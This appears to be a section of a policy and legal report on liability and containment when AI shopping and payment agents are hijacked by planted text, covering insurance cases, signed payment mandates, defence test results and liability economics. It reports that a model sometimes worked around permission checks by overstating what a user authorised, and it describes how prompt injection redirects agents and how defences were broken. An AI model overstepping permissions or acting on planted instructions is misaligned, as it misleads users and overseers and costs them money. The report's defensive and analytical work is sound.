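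These rules do not cover the kettle buyer's loss. The directive lets only individuals claim, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property other than the defective product, or the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Its preamble lists pure economic loss among the harms that do not trigger liability by themselves.

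A family may have a claim against the manufacturer under the directive if planted text makes an agent delete their photographs, but probably not if it makes the agent send €900 to a thief. To recover the money, they would have to rely on their contract or national tort law, which varies a good deal. French law can compensate financial loss caused by carelessness, while German law generally requires a more specific basis for the claim. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

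### Getting the money back from the attacker

Victims can sue the attacker for fraud, but acting quickly usually matters more than which claim they bring. The FBI has a team that asks banks to freeze money recently sent to fraudsters. In 2023 it reported freezing about 71% of the money in the roughly 3,000 cases it handled. The company in the invoice case might recover something this way if it noticed the payment within a day or two. The seller in the price case has a better chance of finding the attacker, who had to give a delivery address. In the shopping case, the person who planted the text may have received none of the $900, although a marketer who earned a commission on the sale would have left a trail.

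### Will a crime policy cover an injected payment?

Many businesses insure against computer fraud under a crime policy or a cyber policy with similar wording. Insurers have often argued that this insurance covers hacking but not payments the company made voluntarily because someone deceived it. In July 2018, two federal appeals courts rejected versions of that argument.

In *Medidata Solutions v. Federal Insurance*, a thief used computer code to make emails appear to come from a company's president, and employees wired nearly $4.8 million abroad. The policy covered fraudulent entry of data into the company's computer system and fraudulent changes to its data. The Second Circuit held that the policy covered the disguised emails and that the loss was direct even though employees had sent the money.

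In *American Tooling Center v. Travelers*, a manufacturer paid about $834,000 to someone posing as one of its suppliers. Its Travelers policy covered losses from the use of a computer to fraudulently cause a transfer. Travelers argued that this required the fraudster to gain control of the manufacturer's computer, but the Sixth Circuit found no such requirement in the wording.

The company in the invoice case could rely on both decisions. An injected payment is arguably closer to hacking than what happened in either of them, because the planted text changed what the company's own software did.

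The insurer would cite *Apache v. Great American* (2016), in which an oil company's staff phoned a number in a fraudster's letter to confirm new bank details. The Fifth Circuit refused cover because the email carrying the letter was only incidental to payments the company had authorised. The insurer also won *InComm v. Great American* (2018), although the fraud exploited software. Cardholders redeemed the same prepaid credit several times by phoning an automated system simultaneously, and the company lost about $11.4 million. The Eleventh Circuit held that the loss did not result directly from the calls because the money stayed in a bank account until the cardholders spent it, a delay that does not occur when a bank transfer goes straight to a thief.

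Some policy clauses depend on what people did, so using an AI agent could change how much the insurer pays. In *Mississippi Silicon Holdings v. Axis* (2021), a manufacturer lost just over $1 million to fraudsters who sent it false bank details. Its policy covered up to $1 million for computer transfers made without its knowledge or consent, but only $100,000 for payments employees made because of fraudulent instructions. The Fifth Circuit allowed only the smaller amount because the employees knew they were making the payments. If a hijacked agent had sent the money without any employee knowing, the company could claim the higher limit. The insurer would reply that the company had consented in advance by letting the agent pay invoices.

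The loss might also fall outside both kinds of cover. The smaller cover often applies only if an employee relied on the fraudulent instruction, and an AI agent is not an employee.

Reading the policy literally could also help the company. In *Aqua Star v. Travelers* (2018), the Ninth Circuit upheld an exclusion for losses resulting from data entered by a "natural person" with authority to use the company's computer system. Employees had entered a fraudster's bank details. The exclusion would not seem to apply if an AI agent had entered them, though insurers can rewrite it at renewal.

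No court appears to have applied a crime policy to an injected payment. The company in the invoice case has a reasonable claim if its policy resembles the one in *American Tooling*, but a much weaker claim if the policy excludes voluntary transfers. The kettle buyer probably has no useful insurance. Standard US home insurance includes about $500 of cover for unauthorised card use, but excludes use by a person the policyholder entrusted with the card. As with Regulation E, it is unclear how that exclusion applies to software.

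### New AI exclusions and AI cover

Some insurance wording now excludes AI explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. These apply to general liability insurance, which mainly covers injuries, property damage and claims such as defamation, so they do not remove computer fraud cover from a crime policy. In 2025, the insurer W. R. Berkley introduced a much broader AI exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability and professional errors. A deployer whose policy has this exclusion could have to pay for its own defence if a customer sued over a hijacked agent.

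In 2025 Armilla began offering insurance through Lloyd's of London for losses from underperforming AI tools. The insurance pays only if the AI performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. It may not cover a hijacking, since an agent that was always vulnerable to planted text has not become worse. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, links insurance for AI agents to audits against its own safety and security standard.

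A deployer shopping for such a policy should check whether it covers money the agent sends to a thief, because insurance against customers' lawsuits would not replace the missing $48,000.

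## What can each party do to contain a hijacked agent, and how well does it work?

The kettle buyer and the company that paid the false invoice will probably recover little from providers or insurers. Both would have lost less with containment, which means limiting what an agent can do after it reads planted text.

No single party controls all the precautions that can contain a hijacked agent. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) divides the work among developers, deployers and users. Developers have to keep improving their models' defences, while deployers can use conventional controls such as sandboxes, which restrict what software can reach regardless of what the model outputs. Merchants, banks and card networks can add their own checks. This division matters for liability because making a party pay for losses can encourage only the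 precautions that party is able to take.

### Limits that users and deployers can set

The kettle buyer set a limit, but only as a sentence in a request. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) uses a flight booking to explain the problem. A user can give an agent a card number and tell it to keep to a budget, but the budget holds only if the agent behaves as intended. The paper proposes that a booking service store the card and enforce the limit itself. A prepaid card with $100 on it would have protected the kettle buyer in the same way, because the $900 order would have failed at the checkout.

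The company in the invoice case can similarly set its bank or payment software to send money only to account numbers that an employee has checked. The thief's $48,000 payment would then fail. In the price case, the seller can put a minimum price in its ordering system, so its sales agent can discuss discounts but cannot sell for $1.

The agent must not be able to change these limits. An agent that can edit supplier records can add the thief to the approved list and pay him. Agents may also get around controls when no attacker is involved. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's September 2026 system card, reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around broken permission checks to complete a task, including by overstating what the user had authorised.

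Strict limits also block purchases the user would have wanted, such as a better kettle at $104. Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent* describes a hypothetical restaurant group whose agent may spend up to $3,000 a week on fresh ingredients from approved suppliers. A supplier offers a discounted bundle that includes vegetables, knives and spirits. The payment system approves the vegetables, blocks the rest and prompts a manager to decide whether the saving justifies an exception.

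Asking a person for approval works only if they read the request, and there is good evidence from web browsers that people often don't. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, studied more than 25 million browser warnings and found that Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate but only about a quarter of those about malware and phishing, so people do not ignore every warning. A clerk who approves 200 routine invoices a day will probably stop reading them. Asking only when an account number is new gives the clerk a reason to look.

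The confirmation screen should take the amount and account number from the payment system, because an agent that has read planted text may also get the summary wrong.

Most consumers seem to want to make the final decision themselves. Mastercard cites a survey of 26,000 people in 16 countries in which only 9% were open to letting an agent buy things on its own, even within limits they had set.

### How often do attacks still work?

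Providers train their models to ignore instructions in the material they read, and the results have improved quickly. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios of a browser test. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports a further improvement in September, but it also says that a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1 is accepting claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. Planted text can easily contain such a claim.

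Attack success rates depend heavily on the test. Anthropic reported a rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8 in its browser agent, but the same model's rate in the Gray Swan test was nearly 70 times higher. Anthropic's June system card, cited in Digital Applied (2026), covers adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts the injected text to the defence, as a real attacker would. These attacks succeeded 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8 as a coding agent, and 0.41% of the time against the newer Fable 5.

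If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true attack success rate of about 2% could still produce no successes. Even a low rate matters when agents read many pages. If one web page in 10,000 contains planted text, and the text works 1% of the time, a provider whose agents read ten million pages a day would have about ten hijacked agents a day.

Published defences have often failed against attackers who study them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Using automated search and human testers, the team broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The study predates the 2026 models, so it doesn't show that Opus 5 would fail as badly, but it is a good reason to give little weight to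 a low attack success rate measured on a fixed set of known attacks.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone can fully prevent prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), it compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by telling the database which part of a request is a command and which part is data. A language model does not separate the two internally, so the centre recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks. It adds that a language model may be the wrong tool where the remaining risk is intolerable. OpenAI has also said that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

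### Keeping planted text away from the controls

A provider can also design the agent so that a successful injection achieves less. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a strict rule from a paper on agent design. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. A shopping agent acting on its own can hardly follow this rule, since it has to read product pages and then buy something.

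A partial solution is to divide the work between two models. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model sees only the user's request and plans the steps, while a second reads the untrusted material but cannot use any tools. Conventional software tracks where each piece of information came from and checks that source before the system acts. The software could then accept an amount from an invoice but refuse a new account number.

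An agent with this protection completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an agent without it. The protection would also help the kettle buyer less than the company, because planted text can be a false claim about stock instead of a command, and the agent has to use product information to choose a kettle.

Providers can also monitor an agent's actions and pause it when they don't fit its task. If an agent looking for kettles puts an espresso machine in the basket, the mismatch is easy to detect. A switch from one kettle to another is much harder to detect because it looks like ordinary shopping.

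### What merchants, card networks and banks can add

A merchant can strip hidden text from its listings and reviews before an agent sees them, and hold back reviews that address software instead of shoppers. It will have more trouble catching a plausible lie about a product, and it can do nothing about text the agent read on another site.

Merchants also need to know which agents they are dealing with. South and colleagues propose an approach they call authenticated delegation, in which credentials would let a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a particular user, and that the user has given it the necessary permissions. It would extend the existing login standards that let a calendar app, for instance, see a user's appointments without the user's password.

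The card networks have already built parts of this. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) reports that Visa's and Mastercard's systems have handled real purchases by agents since December 2025. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its messages to a merchant's website, and the merchant checks the signature against a list of approved agents' keys. This helps the merchant tell an approved shopping agent from an unknown bot or an impostor.

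But a hijacked agent is still the approved agent and has the right key, so it would pass Visa's identity check while buying the espresso machine. Mastercard's Agent Pay can do more in the shopping case because it uses tokens, which stand in for the card number and can carry limits. Mastercard gives the example of a token for "groceries, under $200, from these three merchants". If the kettle buyer's token had a $100 limit, the network could decline the espresso machine order without determining whether the agent had been hijacked.

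GLEIF, which oversees a global system of identifiers for companies, wants businesses to have similar credentials showing which company an agent represents and what it may do. It also points out that companies may run groups of short-lived agents and would then have to issue and cancel credentials constantly, so requiring an outside body to approve each one could be too slow.

Banks can delay unusual payments. Since October 2024, UK rules have allowed a bank to hold a payment for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and needs time to investigate. In the invoice case, even a one-day delay on the first payment to a new account would give an employee time to call the supplier. But delaying the first payment to every new account would make many honest suppliers wait for their money.

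### How a signed mandate works

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, brings several of these checks together. It divides the user's permission into two signed records: a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which covers how it may pay. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out how this works when the user is absent. For the kettle, the steps would be:

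1. The buyer asks for a kettle for no more than $100. The agent turns the request into draft mandates, with limits on the products, shops and price.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in a wallet app, shows the drafts to the buyer. This screen has to run on conventional software, without a language model. The buyer approves the drafts, for instance with a fingerprint, and the software signs them. These mandates are "open" because they set limits without naming a final purchase.
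3. The agent shops alone. When it has filled a cart, the merchant sends it a signed record of the items and price.
4. The agent uses its own digital key to sign "closed" mandates for that cart. The open mandates identify this key, so another agent cannot use them.
5. The company that holds the buyer's card details, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment against the buyer's limits. If everything matches, it releases a payment token for this purchase.
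6. The merchant checks the cart against the limits on products and shops. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to that cart, and both return signed receipts.

If the buyer is present, they see the final cart and approve it directly. If a merchant or wallet cannot verify a limit, it can call an absent buyer back to review and approve the cart.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires merchants and wallets to run their checks in deterministic code, because an attacker may control the agent. Planted text that might lead a language model to treat $900 as less than $100 cannot change the result of a program that compares the two numbers.

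### The kettle buyer with a $100 mandate

How much this helps depends on what the buyer signed. In the examples below, every merchant is honest except where the table mentions the attacker's shop.

| What the buyer signed | What the hijacked agent tries to buy | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A limit of $100 | The $900 espresso machine | The wallet refuses to release the payment token. |
| A limit of $100 | A poor kettle for $95 | The purchase goes through. |
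| A limit of $100 and a list of three kettles | A different kettle for $95 | The merchant rejects the cart. |
| A limit of $100 and a list of approved payees | A $95 kettle from the attacker's shop | The wallet refuses, because the shop is not on the list. |

The buyer's list of approved payees matters because AP2 relies on the merchant to check the products. A dishonest merchant could skip that check, but the wallet would still compare the payee with the list.

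The second row shows the main weakness. AP2's limits are meant only to cap the buyer's loss. If the $95 kettle is worth $30, the buyer loses $65 rather than several hundred dollars. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who can take $65 from each of thousands of buyers may still be satisfied.

A list of acceptable kettles would prevent this, but someone has to choose them. If the agent searches the web before it drafts the mandate, planted text can put the attacker's kettle on the list or raise the price limit. The buyer would then have to notice the wrong kettle or limit on the approval screen. It is safer for the agent to draft the price limit before it reads any product pages, and for the buyer to check any product list added later.

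A hijacked agent might also try to use one mandate twice, buying a $95 kettle from each of two shops. AP2 prohibits the agent from signing for the second kettle unless it has a receipt showing that the first purchase was rejected. It suggests having conventional software check each mandate before the agent signs it, but does not require this. Wallets and payment networks may reject overlapping purchases but do not have to. Whether the $100 limit covers the whole errand can therefore depend on how well the provider built the agent.

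The price limit is in the payment mandate, which goes to the wallet and the merchant's payment processor. The merchant itself receives the checkout mandate, so if the wallet wrongly approved the $900 order, the merchant could still argue that it did not know about the limit.

### What the records prove

In a dispute, AP2's mandates and receipts can show what limits the user approved, what the merchant offered and what the agent bought. They can also show who missed a check. If the $900 payment went through despite a $100 limit, the wallet should have stopped it. If the agent bought a kettle that was not on the list, the merchant should have refused the order.

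The records are much less useful for the $95 kettle. They show a valid limit, a purchase within it and correct signatures, but not what the agent read or why it chose that kettle. A merchant could present them as proof that the buyer authorised the sale, and they do support that argument, since the buyer agreed to let the agent choose any kettle for up to $100. To prove a hijacking, the buyer would need the provider's logs or a copy of the page with the planted text.

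A signed mandate may not prove that the buyer approved it. AP2 lets the agent's provider sign the mandate with its own key after the buyer approves it, so the signature proves only that the provider recorded an approval. That record could be wrong if the provider's screen was faulty or the agent gained access to the key, and the provider would have an interest in defending it.

In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) criticises AP2 for recording a purchase without deciding who bears the loss. AP2 also does not specify how long each company must keep the evidence or how anyone can retrieve it. The kettle buyer may have to ask the merchant or the provider for the checkout mandate, and either could be the buyer's opponent in the dispute.

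AP2 leaves liability open partly by choice. Its documentation says it aims to supply evidence that helps payment networks establish their own liability rules. A technical protocol probably should not determine who owes whom $95. But the networks have not given a clear answer either. Mastercard asks who should be liable when an agent stays within the formal terms of a mandate but does something the user did not believe they had authorised.

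Luitel also proposes that the provider keep the user's original words next to the limits it derived from them, and that every company involved record the same reference number for the task. If a buyer had asked the agent to find a kettle but not buy one, these records would show whether the ban on buying was missing from the mandate or a merchant had ignored it.

The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users under its rules to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for verifying what a user has delegated. According to Luitel, the bill would not expressly require records that link the provider, the merchant and the payment service. NIST's draft plan from February starts with agents inside organisations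 and leaves out those from untrusted outside sources. A merchant may see the kettle buyer's agent as one of these outside agents.

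## Which liability rule would make the parties invest in containment?

The kettle buyer, the agent's provider and the merchant can each do something to stop the $900 espresso order, but every measure requires money or time. A party that won't bear the loss has little financial reason to invest in one. Economists have studied this problem in accident law since the 1960s, and their methods can help compare the rules a court or legislature might apply to a hijacked agent.

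### Who should take precautions?

The idea of the least-cost avoider comes from the law professor Guido Calabresi. *Insurance Externality* (1990) credits him as the first to argue that accident law should minimise the costs of accidents. Calabresi counted the cost of precautions as well as the harm, so spending $5 to avoid an expected loss of $2 would be a waste.

In 1947, the US judge Learned Hand put a similar idea into a formula in a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. A party is careless if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. *Hand Rule Damages for Incompensable Losses* (Cooter, 2003) describes the threshold as the point where a reasonable person is indifferent between less risk and more spending on precaution. Few precautions prevent every loss, so economists compare a precaution's cost with the expected loss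 it would avoid.

Looking for a single least-cost avoider can mislead, because several parties may each need to take care. The economist Steven Shavell, who analysed such accidents in 1980, also showed that how much people do a risky activity matters as well as how carefully they do it. A provider that takes every reasonable precaution but pays for none of the remaining losses may have its agents do too many risky tasks.

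*Agency Law and Contract Formation* (Rasmusen, 2004) applies this reasoning to agents who make contracts their principals didn't want. The principal can choose and supervise the agent, while the third party is present when the deal is made and can notice a gross error or call the principal. Contract law usually either enforces an agreement or doesn't. The third party has no reason to be careful if courts always enforce the agent's deals, and neither does the principal if courts never enforce them. Splitting the loss gives both parties some reason to be careful, but not enough. Tort law often avoids this problem by making liability depend on how careful each party was.

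Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin set out three aims for allocating payment losses in *A Theory of Loss Allocation for Consumer Payments* (1987). The law should place a loss on someone who can spread it cheaply, as a bank can across millions of customers. It should encourage whoever can reduce losses most cheaply to do so. And it should keep down the cost of working out who owes what and making them pay. A rule with perfect incentives may still be a poor one if every $900 dispute needs an expert witness.

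### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose attackers hijack one agent purchase in 500, and each time $900 is lost for good, perhaps because the agent bought a gift card for a thief. The expected loss is $900 divided by 500, or $1.80 per purchase. Three measures are available:

- The user can review each purchase, which takes $2.00 worth of time and prevents 50% of losses.
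- The provider can isolate the agent's spending controls from the text it reads, which costs $0.20 per purchase and prevents 70%.
- The merchant can check each order against a signed mandate, which costs $0.10 and prevents 40% of whatever losses remain.

Each party knows these numbers and cares only about its own costs, and they cannot bargain with one another.

| Who bears the loss? | What do they do? | Precautions | Remaining loss | Total cost |
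|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Nothing, because a $2.00 review would save only $0.90 | $0 | $1.80 | $1.80 |
| Merchants | Check mandates, which saves $0.72 | $0.10 | $1.08 | $1.18 |
| Providers | Isolate the agent, which saves $1.26 | $0.20 | $0.54 | $0.74 |
| Provider and merchant, each only if it skips its own measure | Take both measures | $0.30 | $0.324 | $0.624 |

The last row shows a fault rule. The provider and the merchant each pay for the extra losses they cause by skipping their own measure, and users bear the rest. If the merchant is checking mandates, a provider that skipped isolation would raise the expected loss from $0.324 to $1.08, so it would owe $0.756 to save $0.20. A merchant that skipped its check would owe $0.216 to save $0.10, so both are better off taking their measures.

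Most of the improvement comes from moving the loss away from users, who have no precaution worth taking. Getting the merchant to run its check saves only another $0.116 per purchase. Splitting every loss equally among all three parties would not achieve that saving, because the merchant would have to spend $0.10 on the check and would save only a third of $0.216, or about $0.07. Rasmusen identifies this weakness in loss sharing.

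### When does another rule win?

The fault rule has the lowest total cost in this example partly because disputes are assumed to be free. Suppose instead that finding out which party skipped which measure costs $400 per hijacking, and that nobody needs to find out if the provider always pays. With both measures in place, attackers succeed in 0.36 purchases per thousand, so disputes add $0.144 per purchase. That raises the total cost of the fault rule to $0.768 per purchase, compared with $0.74 if the provider always pays. Disputes about what an agent read could easily cost more than $400.

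The case for making users bear the loss is much stronger if they have a low-effort precaution. If the review is replaced with a card limit that takes $0.05 worth of effort and prevents 80% of losses, users who bear the loss will set the limit, and the total falls to $0.41. Provider liability still costs $0.74, because users who expect full compensation have no reason to set a limit. The fault rule would do slightly better than either, at $0.358 before dispute costs, because the provider would isolate the agent and users would set limits to avoid the remaining losses. The merchant's check would no longer be worth its cost.

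Isolation may also work less well than the example assumes, especially against plausible lies planted about a product. If it prevents 10% of losses instead of 70%, a provider that bears the loss won't pay for it. Merchant liability then costs $1.18 and provider liability costs $1.80.

The size of the payment matters too. A review is not worth the kettle buyer's time, but at the same odds, a $48,000 invoice has an expected loss of $96. Isolation reduces this to $28.80, and a $2.00 review by an employee would then save $14.40. A company that expects its provider to cover every loss has no reason to do that review, so the company should keep some of the risk.

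Courts must therefore decide separately who should bear the losses that occur even though everyone was careful. They have traditionally left these losses entirely with either the injurer or the victim, but Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016), in *Sharing Residual Liability*, find that sharing them may sometimes be best. For a consumer purchase, it makes sense for the provider to bear the loss, because it can cover such losses by adding a few cents to its price, while losing $900 could leave a household short for the month. For a large business payment, it makes more sense to leave part of the loss with the deployer.

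### What do the existing rules reward?

Apparent authority usually makes the kettle buyer pay for an order that looks ordinary. In the example, that costs $1.80 per purchase, because neither the provider nor the merchant has a reason to invest in containment. The *Hydrolevel* majority's deterrence argument assumed a principal that could supervise its agents, but a consumer has few ways to supervise a language model.

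The rule could give merchants an incentive if courts expected them to check mandates as part of a reasonable inquiry, and the total would then fall to $1.18. But at present, a merchant that never accepts mandates is in a better position than one that receives the buyer's $100 limit. Courts could remove this advantage by treating a merchant that declines a cheap and widely available check as if it had seen the limit.

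Rasmusen also finds an economic reason for a rule that would help merchants who mistake an agent for its user. In *Watteau v. Fenwick* (1892), brewers who owned a beer-house had forbidden its manager to buy cigars. The manager's name was over the door, and a supplier who thought he owned the business sold him cigars on credit. The court made the brewers pay. They could have supervised the manager or put up their own name, while the supplier had no reason to ask whether he worked for someone else. A merchant that mistakes an agent for its user is in the supplier's position, but the kettle buyer has much less control over the agent than the brewers had over their manager.

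Ratification matters only after the purchase, so it does little to encourage isolation or mandate checks. It can encourage buyers to return things promptly, which may be worth more than either. If the agent bought an espresso machine that the merchant can resell after $40 of postage and handling, a prompt return reduces the expected loss from $1.80 to $0.08 per purchase. None of the three measures would then be worth its cost. But a buyer has to look at the order to return it promptly, and because ratification requires knowledge, a company can benefit from not looking.

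The banks' new terms resemble the rule that users pay for the loss. They would work reasonably well if customers could easily limit what an agent can do in their accounts. But customers who give an agent their ordinary password often can't set such limits unless the bank offers a separate login with its own spending limit. The terms therefore put the loss on customers while weakening the bank's incentive to build the control customers need. Federal refund rules preserve some of that incentive because a bank cannot contract out of them.

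### Would contracts correct a bad rule?

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would reach the efficient result no matter which of them the law made liable. In the example, users who bear the loss would pay the provider $0.20 for isolation that saves them $1.26, and pay the merchant $0.10 to check mandates. Total costs would fall to $0.624 under every rule, and the choice of rule would affect only who ended up richer. Gabison and Xian rely on the same idea when they suggest that providers and users divide the risk by contract.

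There is some sign of such bargaining. American Express, for instance, covers agents' purchases, so cardholders can choose a payment method partly for its protection. Gillette and Walt (2008), in *Uniformity and Diversity in Payment Systems*, suggest that people might prefer a short menu of payment methods, each with its own default rules on losses. But this only helps people who know the rules, and few shoppers know that apparent authority matters for a credit card but not for a debit card. Gillette and Walt find the reason for that difference unclear.

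The providers' standard terms are poor evidence that users have agreed to an efficient division of the risk. Most users don't read them, and nobody can negotiate a higher liability cap for a $20 subscription. Even a careful reader can't see whether the provider has isolated the agent's spending controls. A provider that spends $0.20 on isolation looks the same to customers as one that only claims to, so the first may be unable to charge more. An outside certificate could help if the certifier tests against attackers who adapt.

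Parties can usually contract around a bad liability rule, but here the agent whose errors cause the problem also makes the contract, a difficulty Rasmusen noticed with human agents. A hijacked agent could accept a merchant's term that makes the user responsible for everything the agent orders. The user can avoid this by agreeing to terms in advance through a separate approval screen, but not with every merchant the agent might visit.

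Insolvency weakens both contracts and liability rules. Suppose a start-up with $1 million in assets runs agents that make ten million purchases a year. Without isolation, the expected losses are $18 million, but the owners can lose only $1 million. Isolation would cost $2 million, so the owners are better off taking the risk. Compulsory insurance or a bond would address this better than larger damages awards, as long as the insurer charges more for badly protected agents.

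Card networks come closer to Coase's bargain, because their rules bind thousands of banks and merchants that have never met. But *Private Disordering*, a study of how these rules allocate fraud losses, concludes that they fall short of the efficient outcome. It recommends that regulators coordinate card security through a body that properly represents everyone in the network, and defends the federal caps on what consumers owe. The existing network rules may not cover agent providers, which are a new party.

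### Too much caution and too little

A party that bears the whole loss may protect itself in ways that cost others more than they save. A provider could ask users to confirm every purchase. In the example, confirmation would cut the provider's remaining expected loss from $0.54 to $0.27 and cost it almost nothing, but each user would spend $2.00 worth of time. The total would be $2.47, more than if the law had left the loss with users. Competition should limit this, since people will leave an agent that keeps asking, but a provider with few rivals could keep asking anyway.

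Banks can go further and stop agents from making payments. Four of the largest US banks now let customers' outside agents look at accounts but not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). This prevents some hijackings, but it also blocks all the useful payments those agents would have made. Fear of having to give refunds is a plausible reason for the ban, but the banks also have a commercial motive, so the ban is not clear evidence of over-deterrence.

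Other businesses are split. In a survey of 500 fraud and security leaders in the US and UK, 48% said they let legitimate agents in by default and 31% said they blocked them unless specifically allowed. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* reports that blocking legitimate bots costs organisations an average of $3 million a year in lost revenue. The survey came from Darwinium, a fraud-prevention vendor that benefits if companies think they need help telling good agents from bad.

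Full compensation has the opposite danger, moral hazard, in which people take less care because somebody else pays. Making users bear a small share of each loss might help. In the card-limit version of the example, a $50 share would give users enough reason to set the limit if nobody else took precautions. But once the provider had isolated the agent, hijackings would be so rare that the limit would save the user only about two cents, not enough to justify the effort of setting it. It would be simpler for the provider to set a sensible limit by default and let users raise it.

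Some people will also falsely claim a hijacking because they regret a purchase. Requiring them to return what they bought removes most of the temptation if it was an espresso machine, but not if it was a concert ticket they have already used.

Genuine victims have a harder time proving what their agent read, which affects incentives as well as fairness. If only one victim in ten recovers, a provider that is supposed to bear every loss expects to pay only $0.18 per purchase. Isolation would save the provider about $0.13 and cost $0.20, so the provider doesn't invest in it. In the example, isolation is worth paying for only if the provider bears at least roughly 16% of losses. Under the fault rule, the merchant checks mandates on purchases by isolated agents only if it bears at least about 46% of losses.

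Small consumer claims could easily fall below those levels. Rubin, in *The Code, the Consumer, and the Institutional Structure of the Common Law*, argues that when enforcement depends on private lawsuits, consumers often don't sue at all, and merchants will usually outspend those who do. Rubin was writing about commercial law in 1997, but the argument also applies to someone with a $900 claim, no lawyer and a provider that holds the logs. Rubin's remedies include paying successful consumers' legal fees and having public agencies enforce their complaints. For hijackings, a simpler step would be to presume that the user's version of events is correct if the provider cannot produce the agent's records.

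### What banks, regulators and Congress propose

Banks argue that customers should generally be liable for what agents do once customers let them into their accounts. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports that banks extend this to shopping, warning that customers who authorised an AI to buy things may have to pay when it misunderstands. Their best argument is that a bank that refunds every such loss subsidises providers of poorly protected agents, because it usually has no contract allowing it to recover the money from them. But customers who fear a large loss may stop using agents even for low-risk errands. In a Visa survey cited by KSL, only 23% of US consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments.

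In September 2026, six banks, including Bank of America, Capital One and ING, published shared principles for purchases by agents. The principles focus more on evidence than on who pays. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that the banks want each transaction to include a record of what the customer asked the agent to do. That record would make it easy to identify a $900 order placed after a $100 request, but it would help less with the poor $95 kettle. The banks may also struggle to set the standard, since Pizzolato (2026) notes in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that fintech and payment companies are already moving ahead with the technology.

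At the November conference, a New York enforcement attorney disagreed with the banks and said AI providers should bear the losses when an agent exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS. The example supports that view wherever isolation is cheap and effective, and no other party can redesign the agent. But "exceeds its instructions" leaves out the $95 kettle, so the rule would need to cover manipulation as well as overspending.

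Fraud professionals also lean towards holding AI providers liable. In the Darwinium survey, 39% thought the AI company should be liable, 20% the user, 14% the merchant or platform, and 11% the bank or payment processor, while 15% favoured sharing liability according to the circumstances. Two-fifths of the respondents worked for banks and fintechs, which would save money if providers paid.

*New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce* (Pizzolato, 2026) reports that Kaitlin Asrow, acting head of the state's financial regulator, said at a June conference that the agency is interested in preserving the protections consumers already have. Providers could still be made to pay under those protections. A bank could refund the kettle buyer first and then claim the money from the provider, as under the European rules on licensed payment companies. The buyer would avoid a lawsuit,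 and the provider would still have a reason to isolate its agent. The bank could also bring thousands of such claims together.

The Consumer Bankers Association thinks immediate changes to the law may be unnecessary, and prefers private network rules that would bind developers, merchants and banks. Its white paper reports on a symposium where several participants feared that early regulation would stifle innovation, and only a small minority wanted legislation. Some also doubted that regulators could produce the best behaviour by shifting liability. That doubt is reasonable if regulators don't know what each precaution costs. But waiting leaves the loss where existing rules place it, which in the shopping case is probably on the consumer.

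Several ideas from the symposium address the problems with contracts and proof more directly than a new liability rule would:

- States could license AI providers and require bonds to cover consumers' losses. This would help with insolvent providers, but licensing is expensive for start-ups. Money transmitters can spend $1 million and two years getting licences across the country.
- A standards body could certify agents, and payment networks could refuse those without a certificate. Buyers would then know something about security they cannot see, though the companies writing the standards might favour themselves.
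- Consumers could have a right to dispute an agent's decision and obtain the data behind it, as they can with errors in a credit report. This would help to prove a hijacking, but the process may be too slow for agents that make many purchases a day.

Legal scholars disagree about how much new law is necessary. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises work by Maarten Herbosch, who thinks tort law needs only targeted refinements, and Christoph Busch, who wants policymakers to start designing consumer law that works for machines as well as people.

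The most developed federal proposal is Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act (S. 5051). It would require large online platforms to admit registered agents on the same terms as their users. In return, agents and their providers would owe users duties of care and loyalty, including a duty to follow their instructions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would keep the register and could remove providers that broke the rules. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says civil penalties could be significant because the FTC could seek them for each affected user.

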